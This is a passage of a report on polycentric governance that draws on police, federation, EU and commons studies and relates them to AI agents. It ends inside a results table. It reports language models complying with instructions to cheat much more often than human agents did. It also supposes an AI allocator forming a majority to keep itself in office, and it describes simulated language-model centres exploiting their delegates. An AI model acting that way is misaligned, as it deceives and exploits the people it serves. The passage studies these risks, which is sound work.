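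A study of 44 neighbourhoods in the St. Louis area in 1972 had more mixed results. The table gives the percentage of neighbourhoods in each group that did better than the average on selected measures.

| Measure | Up to 10 officers | 11 to 76 officers | 436 or 2,200 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents were victims of crime | 78 | 42 | 45 |
| Police assisted more residents | 33 | 67 | 36 |
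| Fewer residents knew someone the police had mistreated | 44 | 46 | 63 |
| More thought police responded very rapidly | 33 | 79 | 9 |
| More thought police did an outstanding job | 44 | 67 | 9 |
| More thought police treated everyone equally | 78 | 46 | 45 |

Medium-sized departments did best on assistance and speed, and the smallest did best on victimisation and equal treatment. Large departments' only advantage was that fewer of their residents knew someone the police had mistreated. These percentages are rough because the smallest departments served only nine of the neighbourhoods, so a single neighbourhood changes their figure by 11 percentage points.

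Large organisations also have advantages in work that does not require local knowledge. In later research on 80 metropolitan areas, police services were more efficient where many departments ran their own patrols but only a few bodies provided radio communications and crime laboratories. The evidence favours choosing a suitable scale for each task over making every police body small.

Overlap had practical benefits too. In Nashville, police from the small town of Berry Hill routinely patrolled beyond its boundary and sometimes answered calls for the metropolitan department, whose patrols left the streets during roll call three times a day. The neighbourhood that represented the large department therefore received some of its protection from the small one, so the true difference between the two departments may have been larger than the survey suggested.

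None of the studies assigned residents to departments at random, so people who prefer small towns may move to them and judge their police more generously. Still, the matched design rules out the simplest explanations based on income or housing, and replications in other cities make it less likely that the Indianapolis result was due to chance.

Whitaker and colleagues suspected that local knowledge explained the results. In small departments, officers on patrol met residents more often, information passed through fewer layers of hierarchy that could distort it, and residents could reach the people in charge. AI agents could acquire some of this knowledge if they kept a memory of each neighbourhood and had access to local records. Copies of one model could then serve a hundred towns, each copy with its own town's files. A central department might use such agents to make up for its lack of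 local knowledge, which would weaken this argument for small departments. But the agents would not necessarily give residents access to decision-makers, because an agent with excellent local knowledge may still take its instructions from a distant operator whom no town can replace.

### Yugoslavia's eight votes

The police departments worked within a country whose courts and laws were secure. In Yugoslavia, the common framework broke up. Its 1974 constitution gave extensive powers to six republics and to two autonomous provinces within Serbia. After President Josip Broz Tito died in 1980, the country had a collective presidency with one member from each of the eight units and a chairmanship that rotated every year. Many important federal decisions needed the agreement of the republics and provinces.

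This division of power was careful on paper, but the need for agreement made it hard to respond to foreign debt and rapid inflation. The republics also disagreed about how much the richer ones should pay to support the poorer. Each republic had its own political leadership, and as the ruling communist party weakened, few politicians had reason to appeal to voters across the country.

In 1988 and 1989, allies of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević took over the leadership of Vojvodina, Kosovo and Montenegro. Serbia then controlled four of the eight votes in the presidency. If a decision needs five votes, eight independent members each have one eighth of the voting power by the Banzhaf index. If four of them always vote together, no proposal can pass without the bloc, and the bloc needs only one more vote. The bloc is critical in all 15 winning coalitions, while each of the other four members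 is critical only in the one where it alone joins the bloc. The bloc therefore has 15/19 of the power (about 79 per cent), and each of the others has 1/19 (about 5 per cent).

The calculation treats every coalition as equally likely, which was not true in Yugoslav politics, but the bloc did prove important. It could block decisions, though it needed a fifth vote from one of the other four members to pass them. In May 1991 it stopped the Croatian member, Stipe Mesić, from taking his turn as chairman. A few months earlier, Serbia had secretly drawn the equivalent of about $1.4 billion from the common monetary system to fund its own spending, and the federation had no effective way to punish it.

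Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and war followed. The fighting lasted ten days in Slovenia, which was relatively rich and had few Serb inhabitants. The break-up was catastrophic for Croatia and especially Bosnia. Nationalism, the economic crisis, the end of the Cold War and the choices of particular leaders contributed, so the constitution does not fully explain what happened. But it lacked a credible way for the members and the federal government to check one another, which the theory of self-enforcing federations requires.

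Yugoslavia's arrangement was based on the assumption that eight votes would express eight separate judgments. With AI agents, a single update can break that assumption by changing the behaviour of every copy. Exit is also much easier for software than for a republic. An operator can move its agents from one registry to another in an afternoon, which protects the operator from an abusive registry but also lets it escape a deserved penalty.

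### The European Union's dispute with Hungary and Poland

Members of the European Union can leave lawfully, as Britain did in 2020, but Hungary and Poland wanted to stay. The other members had to deal with two governments that, in the view of EU institutions, were undermining the independence of their own courts while still voting on EU law and receiving EU money.

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union was supposed to cover such cases. In its preventive stage, four fifths of the member states can declare a clear risk of a serious breach of the Union's basic values. In the next stage, the heads of state or government can find that a serious and persistent breach exists. The Council of national ministers can suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote, only after that finding. The accused state does not vote on its own case, but every other state must agree that the breach exists.

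The European Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to protect the other. Excluding the accused state from the vote works against one offender but fails when a second offender can still vote. The Council held hearings on both countries but never voted, even on the preventive stage. Some legal scholars proposed combining the two cases so that neither government could vote on the other's, but the member states did not try this.

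This problem would also arise in an institution with AI members. If a panel excluded an accused agent but let nine copies of it vote, the rule against judging one's own case would have little effect. The panel would have to exclude every agent that shares the accused agent's model or operator.

In December 2020, the EU adopted a regulation that avo:ids the need for unanimity. It lets the Council suspend payments by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission, if breaches of the rule of law affect or seriously risk affecting the EU's budget. Hungary and Poland together had about a tenth of the EU's population and could not block such a vote. They could still block the EU's long-term budget, which required unanimity, and they did so until the other leaders agreed that the Commission would delay using the regulation while the Court of Justice reviewed it. The Court upheld it in February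 2022.

The Commission then opened a case against Hungary and proposed suspending €7.5 billion. In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion, because the ministers accepted that Hungary had made some corrections. Hungary could still bargain over the size of the penalty because it had been holding up a loan to Ukraine and an international agreement on corporate tax, and it dropped both objections during the same negotiations.

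The EU withheld further money from both countries under other rules, some of which made payment depend on court reforms. In December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary's judicial reforms were sufficient to give it access to about €10.2 billion. The decision came the day before a summit at which Hungary could have vetoed the opening of membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission maintained that Hungary had met the conditions, but the European Parliament disagreed and sued. The timing made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the decision was a legal judgment or a political bargain.

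Poland's case ended after voters replaced its government in October 2023. The new government presented a plan to restore judicial independence. The Commission opened access to as much as €137 billion in February 2024 and closed the Article 7 procedure in May. Parts of the plan remained unfinished because Polish presidents opposed the necessary laws. The withheld money may have influenced voters, but they had many other reasons for their choice, so the outcome does not prove that financial pressure worked.

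Hungary's Article 7 procedure was still open at the end of 2025, more than seven years after it began. At the end of 2024, Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion of the suspended money because it had not met the conditions in time. The funds rule therefore cost Hungary money, while Article 7 had cost it almost nothing. Even so, for years the government did not make the changes the EU wanted.

The penalty relied on Hungary having much to lose by leaving the EU and on its dependence on EU money, since it received far more from the EU budget than it paid in. The penalty would be less effective against a state that pays in more than it receives. AI agents do not need money themselves, but their operators do, and agents cannot run without computing power or access to other systems. Computing power and access could play the role of EU funds, as long as the agent's operator has no equally good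 supplier outside the institution.

### Unequal power behind a formal balance

The vetoes and sums of money in the EU dispute were public, but much of the power in a polycentric system is harder to see. Morrison, Adger and colleagues argued in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019) that scholars had concentrated on the structure of such systems and neglected participants' unequal ability to influence goals, procedures and outcomes. Systems with the same number of centres on paper may differ greatly in how concentrated power is in practice.

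Morrison and colleagues distinguish three kinds of power. Power by design is formal authority, such as the right to legislate or tax. Pragmatic power is the discretion of the people who apply the rules, including the discretion not to apply them. Framing power is influence over how people understand an issue and what gets onto the agenda.

They illustrate this with the EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000, which commits member states to restoring their waters through plans for each river basin. Its formal authority comes from the European Parliament and the Council, but local officials aligned with farming interests used their discretion to weaken the standards in individual basins. Agricultural groups also portrayed the directive as interference by distant bureaucrats, and discussion in the basins came to focus on water quality and neglect access and supply. Australian law and World Heritage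 status formally protect the Great Barrier Reef, but officials aligned with industry avoided applying some of the rules to new threats.

Having many centres can hide this behaviour because each can point to another that is formally responsible. Morrison and colleagues say the system may then drift, failing to adapt to a major change in its surroundings, or undergo conversion, in which participants redirect it to new goals while its structure remains. They also stress that power can be useful. New coalitions and monitoring bodies can make a system more open, and cities or religious leaders may push a stalled policy forward.

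Their criticism applies even more strongly to AI systems. A model that summarises every complaint before officials read it has framing power, and one that decides which cases need attention first has pragmatic power. The successful commons mostly involved neighbours of broadly similar ability, who could recognise an excuse because they did the same work. People dealing with a much more capable AI system are not in that position. Counting human participants' votes and vetoes would then overstate their influence.

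### How polycentric systems decline from within

Unequal power is also one of the internal causes of decline that McGinnis, Baldwin and Thiel discussed in *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020). They examined how a polycentric system's normal operation, rather than an outside shock, can damage it. Besides structural inequities, they identified a bias towards small changes, high complexity, deep divisions between groups, coordination failures, and unclear shared norms.

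These weaknesses are connected to the strengths of polycentric governance. When people can raise a complaint in many places, those with money and expertise can look for the one most likely to favour them. If many centres must consent to a reform, they may manage small adjustments but fail when the problem requires a large one, as Yugoslavia did with its debts. Groups that govern themselves separately may also stop seeing themselves as part of a common project. If the centres pursue different aims, they may not agree on whether the system is declining.

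Complexity and poor coordination contributed to the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In 2014, under a state-appointed manager, the city began taking water from the Flint River without adequate corrosion treatment, and lead from the pipes contaminated the water. City, state and federal agencies all had some responsibility for safe water, yet they failed to stop the harm for more than a year. New York City operates under the same federal system, and its water supply is widely regarded as a model of cooperation with upstream communities. The cities' different results depended more on how agencies used their overlapping powers than on how many agencies there were.

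In the Ostrom Workshop talk *PG sustainability and distributed stewardship*, McGinnis argues that scholars have relied too much on the idea that order emerges automatically. He wants them to study how each participant's actions strengthen or undermine the whole system, and he treats its upkeep as a shared responsibility. Part of this duty is easy to see in an acequia, where the irrigation ditch silts up if nobody cleans it. Participants can more easily neglect the upkeep of a system of courts or registries, because each of them benefits from it whether or not they help.

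AI agents could take over tedious upkeep, such as checking old records or reminding centres of unfinished work. But an agent that exists for a single task gains nothing from the system working well in ten years, so an institution would have to give the agent's operator a continuing duty or fund the work separately. The institution would also need to keep some people who understand the work, or it could become unable to tell when the agents were doing it badly.

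There is still little evidence on how these processes unfold. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reviews field research and finds both good and bad outcomes, but most of the studies had not followed systems as they changed. It proposes a framework that traces how a system's context and operation produce outcomes, and how those outcomes then affect the context and operation. For example, a successful water agreement might build trust that makes the next agreement easier, or attract so many new users that the old rules no longer suit the river.

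### The institutions that nobody studied

Scholars are more likely to study institutions that survived than those that vanished. They can interview the members of a working irrigation system and inspect its ditch, but a community that gave up after three years may have left no trace. Studies of its successful neighbours can then make self-government seem safer than it is.

Selection can also make a useless rule look effective. Suppose that 100 communities have the rule and 100 do not, and that half of each group survives, so the rule makes no difference. Researchers find all 100 survivors but only ten of the failures from each group. Five of the ten failures that had the rule left no record of it, and the researchers mistakenly count them as lacking it. In their sample, 50 of the 55 communities with the rule survived, or 91 per cent, compared with 50 of the 65 without it, or 77 per cent.

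The review by Cox and colleagues avoids part of this problem. It includes many failures, and it counts a principle as absent only if there was positive evidence against it. But it covers only failures that somebody found worth describing, and researchers who know that a commons collapsed may look harder for flaws in its rules. The problem is smaller in the police studies, because they compared departments that were all operating at the time. They still left out small departments that had already closed or merged, some of which may have performed badly.

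Among federations, by contrast, famous collapses such as Yugoslavia's attract much attention, while unions that never got beyond a treaty are mostly forgotten. There are also too few federations to separate the effects of their constitutions from those of wealth, war and leadership. The problem is worse for institutions with AI participants, because none has existed long enough to count as a long-term survivor. If only the results of successful pilots are published, the record will be biased from the start. Registries and marketplaces could reduce this bias by announcing their trials in advance and keeping the records of those they abandon.

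## Experiments with people: sanctions, choice of institution and acceptance of AI decision-makers

Experiments can avoid the problem of missing failures because researchers see every group that plays and can randomly assign rules to groups. The drawback is that most participants are strangers who play for small sums for an hour or two.

### Talking and fining

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people who share a resource can keep agreements without an outside authority. Some groups could only talk, some could only fine one another, and some could do both. Elinor Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives detailed results, drawing on a later book by the same three researchers.

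Eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens a round, which they could invest in the shared resource or in an alternative with a fixed return. The first tokens invested in the shared resource paid well, but beyond a certain point each extra token reduced the group's total earnings. The group would earn the most by investing 36 tokens there in total. Theory predicted that self-interested players would invest 64, or eight each, and earn only 39 per cent of the possible maximum.

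The table shows what groups with 25 tokens per person earned on average, as a percentage of that maximum.

| What the group could do | Yield | Yield after the cost of fining and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | 21 |
| Talk once | 55 | 55 |
| Talk before every round | 73 | 73 |
| Fine but not talk | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85 | 67 |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93 | 90 |

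Groups that could fine but not talk did worse than groups that could do neither, because they fined each other far more than the theory predicted. Groups that talked and voted for fines did best, and their members broke only 4 per cent of their agreements. But the last row includes only groups that adopted fines, and these groups may have been more cooperative from the start. The comparison between 9 and 67 per cent is better evidence that talking helps, since the experimenters decided to allow fines in both cases.

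Talking did more than help people find the best plan. In a similar game, the economist Robert Moir simply told participants the best joint strategy, and this changed their behaviour for only one round. Ostrom thinks discussion also lets people make promises, gain trust and criticise those who break their word. An AI adviser that only calculated the best plan might therefore have little effect.

Promises were less reliable when people could do more damage. Groups that talked before every round earned 99 per cent of the maximum when each member had 10 tokens, but 73 per cent when each had 25. Ostrom likens this to farmers cutting trees with handsaws or with chainsaws. Everyone in a group had the same number of tokens, so the experiment does not show what happens when one member can do more damage than the others.

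Penalties can also direct attention to the wrong thing. UC Davis' *What Buckets of Beans Can Tell Us About Fishery Co-Management* describes a game with real fishers in which regulations and the threat of punishment caused the fish stock to collapse in most cases. The researchers think the penalties, which were for using illegal gear, distracted players from preserving the fish. A registry that penalised AI agents only for missing paperwork might have the same problem.

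### Moving to a community with sanctions

People who dislike one community's rules may be able to join another. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach studied this choice in 2006 with 84 people in seven groups of twelve. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people at seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*).

In each of 30 rounds, participants first chose one of two communities, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into that community's common project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among the community's members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In one community, members could spend these on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

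If all twelve people are in one community and eleven contribute everything, the twelfth gains about 17 tokens by contributing nothing. The others need to spend only six tokens on punishment to cancel this gain.

In the original experiment, only 37 per cent of participants chose the community with sanctions in the first round. Its members earned less than the others in the early rounds, partly because they spent tokens on punishment. By the last round, 93 per cent had chosen it. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the maximum of 52. The few people in the community without sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

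Lo Iacono and colleagues fully reproduced these findings in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of people chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was not statistically significant. Sanctions reduced earnings in the early rounds everywhere, so a trial that stopped after four rounds would have favoured the community without them.

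The software shuffled the list of members each round, so nobody could track another person's record. Sanctions still worked because they took effect before the punished member could leave. This is encouraging for institutions with AI agents, because an agent without a lasting identity could likewise pay a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the rules. But someone must be willing to bear the cost of punishing. In the original experiment, about 22 per cent of high contributors punished low contributors. Agents instructed only to maximise their principals' profits might never do so.

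A right to refuse membership may make cooperation harder. *Veto power and coalition formation in the commons* describes a game in which five people who shared a resource could form coalitions. All five joined together more often when a randomly chosen player could impose membership than when people could refuse and make counter-proposals. The right to refuse may still be worth keeping, especially for people who would do badly in the larger coalition.

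### Electing someone to decide

A group can also let one person decide for everyone. Hamman, Weber and Woon studied this in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, with 216 people in 24 groups of nine. Each person received 100 tokens per period. Each token contributed to a public good gave every member 0.15 tokens, so the group received 1.35 tokens in total, but the contributor had a net loss of 0.85.

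For five periods, members decided individually how much to contribute, and average contributions fell from about 45 to 15 per cent. Sixteen groups then began to elect an "allocator" each period, who decided how much every member contributed. In half of these sixteen groups, members could exchange messages before voting. Eight other groups continued without elections, and members of four of them could also exchange messages.

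By period 20, contributions had fallen to about 1 per cent in groups with neither elections nor messages, and to 13 per cent in groups with only messages. They stayed above 85 per cent on average in groups with elections. An allocator could earn 220 tokens by contributing nothing and making everyone else contribute fully, compared with 135 if everyone contributed. But allocators chose full contributions from everyone in 73 per cent of cases and exempted only themselves in 7 per cent.

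Members had seen how much each person contributed in the first five periods, and ten of the 16 groups began by electing their highest contributor. Allocators who made everyone contribute won re-election 93 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for those who exempted only themselves.

The vote gave less protection against a majority. In one group, the allocator proposed that five people contribute nothing and the other four contribute everything, and pointed out that the allocator would then always win by five votes to four. The favoured five earned 160 tokens each and the others 60, less than the 100 they would have had without any public good. This was the most common outcome in that group, although such decisions made up only 3 per cent of the total. The minority had an equal vote in every election, but no right to appeal or leave.

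In a second experiment, with twelve new groups, people chose each period whether to accept the allocator's authority. Those who refused still benefited from the public good. Without messages, few people delegated and groups contributed only 11 per cent of their tokens. The six groups with messages contributed 60 per cent, and three of them contributed fully in most periods. So even when a delegate is effective, people still need to be persuaded to accept it.

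An AI allocator that earned nothing from the game would gain nothing by exempting itself. But if its goal were to stay in office, it could form the same majority of five, and it might be better at working out whom to include.

### Chilean fishers guard their waters

Associations of small-scale fishers on the Chilean coast have exclusive rights to harvest shellfish in certain areas. They patrol these areas themselves, but only the government can punish outsiders. In *Co-enforcement of Common Pool Resources*, Chávez, Murphy and Stranlund (2019) turned this shared responsibility into a game for members of the associations.

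Three insiders could harvest abalone in a blue zone. Three outsiders had their own smaller yellow zone, but could also poach from the blue one. The insiders could talk to each other and spend money on monitoring. In some treatments, each insider chose how much to spend, while in others they voted on an equal amount for all three. The researchers also set the fine for poaching either low or high.

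All four combinations reduced poaching compared with a game without enforcement, and insiders harvested more. But monitoring costs consumed much of the gain, so their net earnings were not consistently higher. Voting led insiders to spend more when the fine was low, though still not enough to make poaching unprofitable on average.

With the high fine, insiders monitored enough to deter anyone who cared only about average earnings. The outsiders kept poaching and lost money on average, although the deterrence formula predicts that breaches will stop once the expected penalty exceeds the gain. The loss occurred among men, while women who poached roughly broke even. Chávez and colleagues doubt that people would keep poaching at a loss for long outside the experiment. Even so, a penalty that is large enough according to the formula may not immediately stop people, or perhaps an AI agent that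 has learned to act in other conditions.

In a related experiment, fishers could choose how many of them joined a coalition to manage a resource and keep outsiders away. Chávez, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions*, report that the coalition often included everyone eligible when monitoring was cheap. Coalitions were significantly smaller when monitoring was impossible. They also tended to be smaller when it was expensive, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

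Chávez and colleagues got different results when they ran the same experiment with Chilean university students. The students formed fewer and smaller coalitions and seldom paid for monitoring, even when it was profitable. On average, coalition members earned no more than they would have under open access. Laboratory experiments often use students, so a failure in the laboratory does not prove that people with experience managing a resource would fail too.

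### Rules designed by an AI system

In the experiments so far, people designed the rules. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested whether an AI system could design rules that people would vote for. Players with unequal starting wealth could contribute to a joint investment, and the rules set each player's share of the proceeds.

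The researchers first trained simulated players to imitate people's contributions and votes. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the results it gets, to find rules that would win a majority. New human players tried these rules and a rival set, then voted for one of them. The AI-designed rules reduced the initial inequality and gave less to people who contributed little relative to their means. These rules won majorities against several standard schemes and rules that human players had designed.

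This 2022 result is good evidence that people may approve of the outcome of rules that an AI system designed. It is much weaker evidence on whether they would accept the AI system as a lawmaker, because the researchers chose the aim, organised the vote and decided which rules were on the ballot. Designing rules to win majority votes could also, in principle, produce rules that exploit a minority, as the allocator in Hamman and colleagues' experiment openly did.

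In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which a planner distributed resources from a common pool. Players could keep what they received or return some of it, with interest. The pool survived only if enough players returned enough. The researchers trained an AI planner to maximise the players' total earnings.

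The AI planner gave out more when the pool was fuller, and temporarily gave less to people who returned little. Human players earned more with it than with two simpler rules, one that gave everyone an equal share and another that gave according to what people had returned. The planner's temporary penalties resemble the graduated sanctions that Elinor Ostrom found in long-lasting commons, although nobody had instructed it to copy them.

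The researchers then studied the planner and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The rule performed about as well as the planner and was more popular with players. This suggests that people value both understanding how a decision is made and what they earn from it, although the rule and the planner may also have differed in other ways that players noticed.

### Delegating dishonesty

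AI delegates may carry out instructions that a human delegate would refuse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they had a reason to lie.

About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. This fell to about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, and to about half when they chose its training data. At most 16 per cent were honest when they only set the machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, because such a vague goal let them profit from a lie without asking the machine to tell one.

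Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, and gave these to human agents and to language models. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die task, 42 per cent of human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent of machine agents. In a task about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. General warnings about ethics had limited effect on the models. Explicitly banning the specific form of cheating worked better, but usually did not stop it completely.

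These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The result still matters for reciprocal constraint, because an organisation that replaces its staff with obedient agents loses the check that officials provide when they refuse unlawful orders. The experiments also support holding principals responsible for the goals they set, since few would have needed to give a written order to cheat.

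### Approval of the result and of the procedure

People may like what an AI system decides but reject its authority to decide. Starke and Lünich (2020) tried to separate these judgments in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, an online survey experiment with 572 people. Each participant read about one of three ways to decide on the EU budget: by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together.

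Starke and Lünich asked participants about three aspects of legitimacy: whether citizens can take part and make themselves heard (input), the quality of the process (throughput), and the results (output). Participants rated politicians alone highest on input. They rated the mixed arrangement of politicians and AI about as highly as politicians alone on throughput and output. They tended to regard decisions by an AI system alone as illegitimate.

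Later work suggests that people may feel less in control even when AI improves results. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people about the use of AI in taxation, welfare and law enforcement. Descriptions that emphasised efficiency increased trust but reduced people's sense of control, a loss that an agency could miss if it measured only satisfaction with its service. When the descriptions also drew attention to decisions that were hard to understand, challenge or reverse, both trust and perceived control fell sharply.

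AI may also discourage people from taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about public discussions in which either people or AI systems did tasks such as moderation. Respondents were less willing to join discussions that used AI and expected them to be lower in quality. This fits the AI safety budget experiment described earlier, whose participants preferred to take part themselves.

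All three surveys asked people to judge descriptions, so their answers may partly reflect what they had heard about AI. Someone who has waited months for a welfare payment may feel differently about an automated system that pays within a day. The players in Koster and colleagues' experiments experienced the results of the rules they chose, but only in a game. A stronger test would let people live with an AI decision-maker for a while, then ask them separately whether they liked its decisions and whether it should keep the power to make them.

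The surveys also provide little evidence about what people do when they disapprove, and stability depends more on such actions than on the ratings. A citizen may call an AI-made budget illegitimate and still pay taxes, or rate it highly and protest after losing a subsidy.

### An experimenter who enforces everything

Participants in these games mostly played for small sums. Ostrom's participants earned $15 to $25 for a session of up to an hour and a half, and a selfish allocator in Hamman and colleagues' experiment earned about 43 cents more per period than an honest one. Larger rewards might tempt more people to cheat, but might also lead them to elect more carefully.

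Researchers also disagree about whether people punish each other outside the laboratory as they do in experiments. Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment increases cooperation in experiments, but finds that evidence from anthropology and the history of commons does not support the view that it works the same way elsewhere. Institutions that develop spontaneously typically rely on methods that are less of a burden to those who use them, and on repeated dealings between the same people. The games may therefore lead researchers to overestimate how much an institution can rely on members to punish each other at a loss to themselves.

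A deeper limitation is that the experimenter enforces the basic rules. The software deducts every fine, and an allocator who loses an election cannot refuse to leave. Participants can decide whether to punish someone, but they cannot take control of the software and abolish punishment. The experiments therefore test behaviour under basic rules that are already secure, and do not show how participants could secure such rules themselves.

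The machines in these experiments also have very limited roles. Koster and colleagues' planner distributes resources according to a fixed aim, and Köbis and colleagues' agents report numbers. Neither bargains over its own position or tries to change who may vote. A more demanding version of the election experiment could give an AI allocator its own budget and let it make private offers to members, including an offer to support a rule that abolishes elections. Researchers could see whether the other members refused, and whether being able to talk among themselves made a difference.

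## A formal model of divided delegation and its test with language-model agents

In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) studied what AI agents do when they can seek office themselves. They built a mathematical model of how large a group can grow before losing a member poses little threat to its leader, then ran simulations in which 30 agents could form, lead and leave groups.

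### Larger groups and weaker threats

Many activities cost less per person in a larger group, as when fishers split the price of hiring a patrol boat. In the model, a constituency consists of a centre and the agents that have delegated decisions to it. Its m members, including the centre, share a fixed cost κ equally in each round. Each member that delegates also bears a private cost ℓ for giving up control over its own decisions. An agent that stays independent pays the whole of κ itself.

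The centre can exploit a delegate by taking an amount d from it in each round. The delegate may respond by leaving, and fewer members then share the cost. One departure raises the centre's share from a third of the cost to a half in a group of three, but only from a thirtieth to a twenty-ninth in a group of 30. As a group grows, each member's share of the cost falls, but the centre also loses less when one member leaves. In the deterrence formula used earlier, c (the value of the cooperation that others can withdraw) therefore falls as the group grows, even if the centre is no more capable than its delegates.

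### The smallest and largest workable groups

Joining a group of m members saves a delegate κ − κ/m in each round. This makes up for the loss of control if it is at least ℓ, so the smallest attractive group has

κ/(κ − ℓ)

members, rounded up to a whole number and never below two. If ℓ is as large as κ, no group is big enough.

The upper limit depends on what the centre gains and loses by exploiting someone. Delegates can leave only at the end of an epoch, which lasts L rounds, and after each round the interaction continues with probability δ. A centre that exploits one delegate from the start of an epoch can expect to gain

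d(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) = d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ).

With probability α, the delegate detects this and leaves at the end of the epoch. The centre's share of the cost then rises by κ/(m − 1) − κ/m, which equals κ/(m(m − 1)). The model assumes that nobody takes the delegate's place, so the centre bears the increase for as long as the interaction lasts. Its expected loss is

αδ^L · κ/(m(m − 1)) · 1/(1 − δ).

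The threat of exit deters the centre if this loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L/(d(1 − δ^L)).

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a group within this limit accountable. For their simulations, they set κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99, L = 5 and α = 1. The smallest attractive group then has three members (1/0.4 = 2.5, rounded up). Since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951, m(m − 1) can be at most 0.951/(0.4 × 0.049), or about 48.5. The largest accountable group therefore has seven members, since 7 × 6 = 42 and 8 × 7 = 56. The table shows what these values mean for each side.

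| Members | Delegate's gain per round from joining, if not exploited | Centre's expected gain from exploiting one delegate | Centre's expected loss if that delegate leaves for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | 1.96 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.96 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

For all 30 agents to belong to groups of three to seven, there must be between five centres (30/7, rounded up) and ten (30/3). Under these assumptions, only a polycentric arrangement lets everyone delegate to a centre that the threat of exit can deter.

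This arrangement does not have the lowest total cost. Counting both the fixed costs and the loss of control, 30 agents would together lose 18.4 a round in one group, 20 in five groups of six, 22 in ten groups of three, and 30 if they all stayed independent. By forming five groups instead of one, the agents in effect give up 1.6 a round to be able to discipline the centres by leaving.

The range narrows quickly if exit becomes less reliable. If α is 0.5, because delegates detect only half of the exploitation or leave only half the time, m(m − 1) cannot exceed about 24.3. The largest accountable group has five members (5 × 4 = 20, while 6 × 5 = 30), so 30 agents need at least six centres. If α stays at 1 but delegates must stay for 20 rounds, 0.99²⁰ is about 0.818 and the limit is 0.818/(0.4 × 0.182), or about 11.2. The largest accountable group then has three members (3 × 2 = 6, while 4 ×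 3 = 12). Every group would need exactly three members, so 31 agents could not divide themselves this way. With both changes, the limit falls to about 5.6 and no group is both attractive and accountable. A firm is in a similar position if it hands its purchasing to an AI service on a long contract and cannot easily tell when the service favours someone else.

A centre cannot avoid the limit by exploiting several delegates at once, because it loses more from each further departure than from the one before. But a centre that starts well above the limit can gain by shedding members. With the figures above and no replacements, the centre of a group of 30 would gain most by exploiting 23 delegates in one epoch and keeping a group of seven.

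The need for several centres also depends on delegates leaving one by one. If all of them instead left for good as soon as the centre exploited anyone, a centre that exploited one delegate would do best to exploit them all. It would gain about 1.96 from each of its m − 1 delegates but lose its entire saving of 1 − 1/m in every later round. That loss would deter the centre of any group of up to 48 members, so a single centre could serve all 30 agents. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that collective exit, reputation, audits or legal penalties could keep larger groups accountable. Collective exit would require delegates to learn of each other's treatment and agree on a response, the coordination problem that Weingast described.

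### Thirty agents choose their centres

The agents in the simulations ran on GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released with GPT-6 Sol in September 2026. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Luna as the lower-tier model and Sol as the mid-priced one, both less powerful than the flagship GPT-6 Astra.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran five pairs of simulations, each lasting 20 epochs. One simulation in each pair began with a randomly chosen centre in charge of everyone. In the other, all agents began as independents and could volunteer to lead. One volunteer became the first centre, and the rest decided whether to join it.

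After each epoch, exploited delegates had to leave their centres. The centres then decided whether to continue, and their remaining delegates decided whether to stay. Agents without a group could volunteer to lead one, and the software picked one volunteer at random. The others joined an available centre or became independent. All agents could see each group's size, but delegates knew only how their own centres had treated them, and they could not talk to each other.

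| Outcome | Centralised start | Decentralised start |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs counted as polycentric | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' rounds spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of delegates' rounds under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

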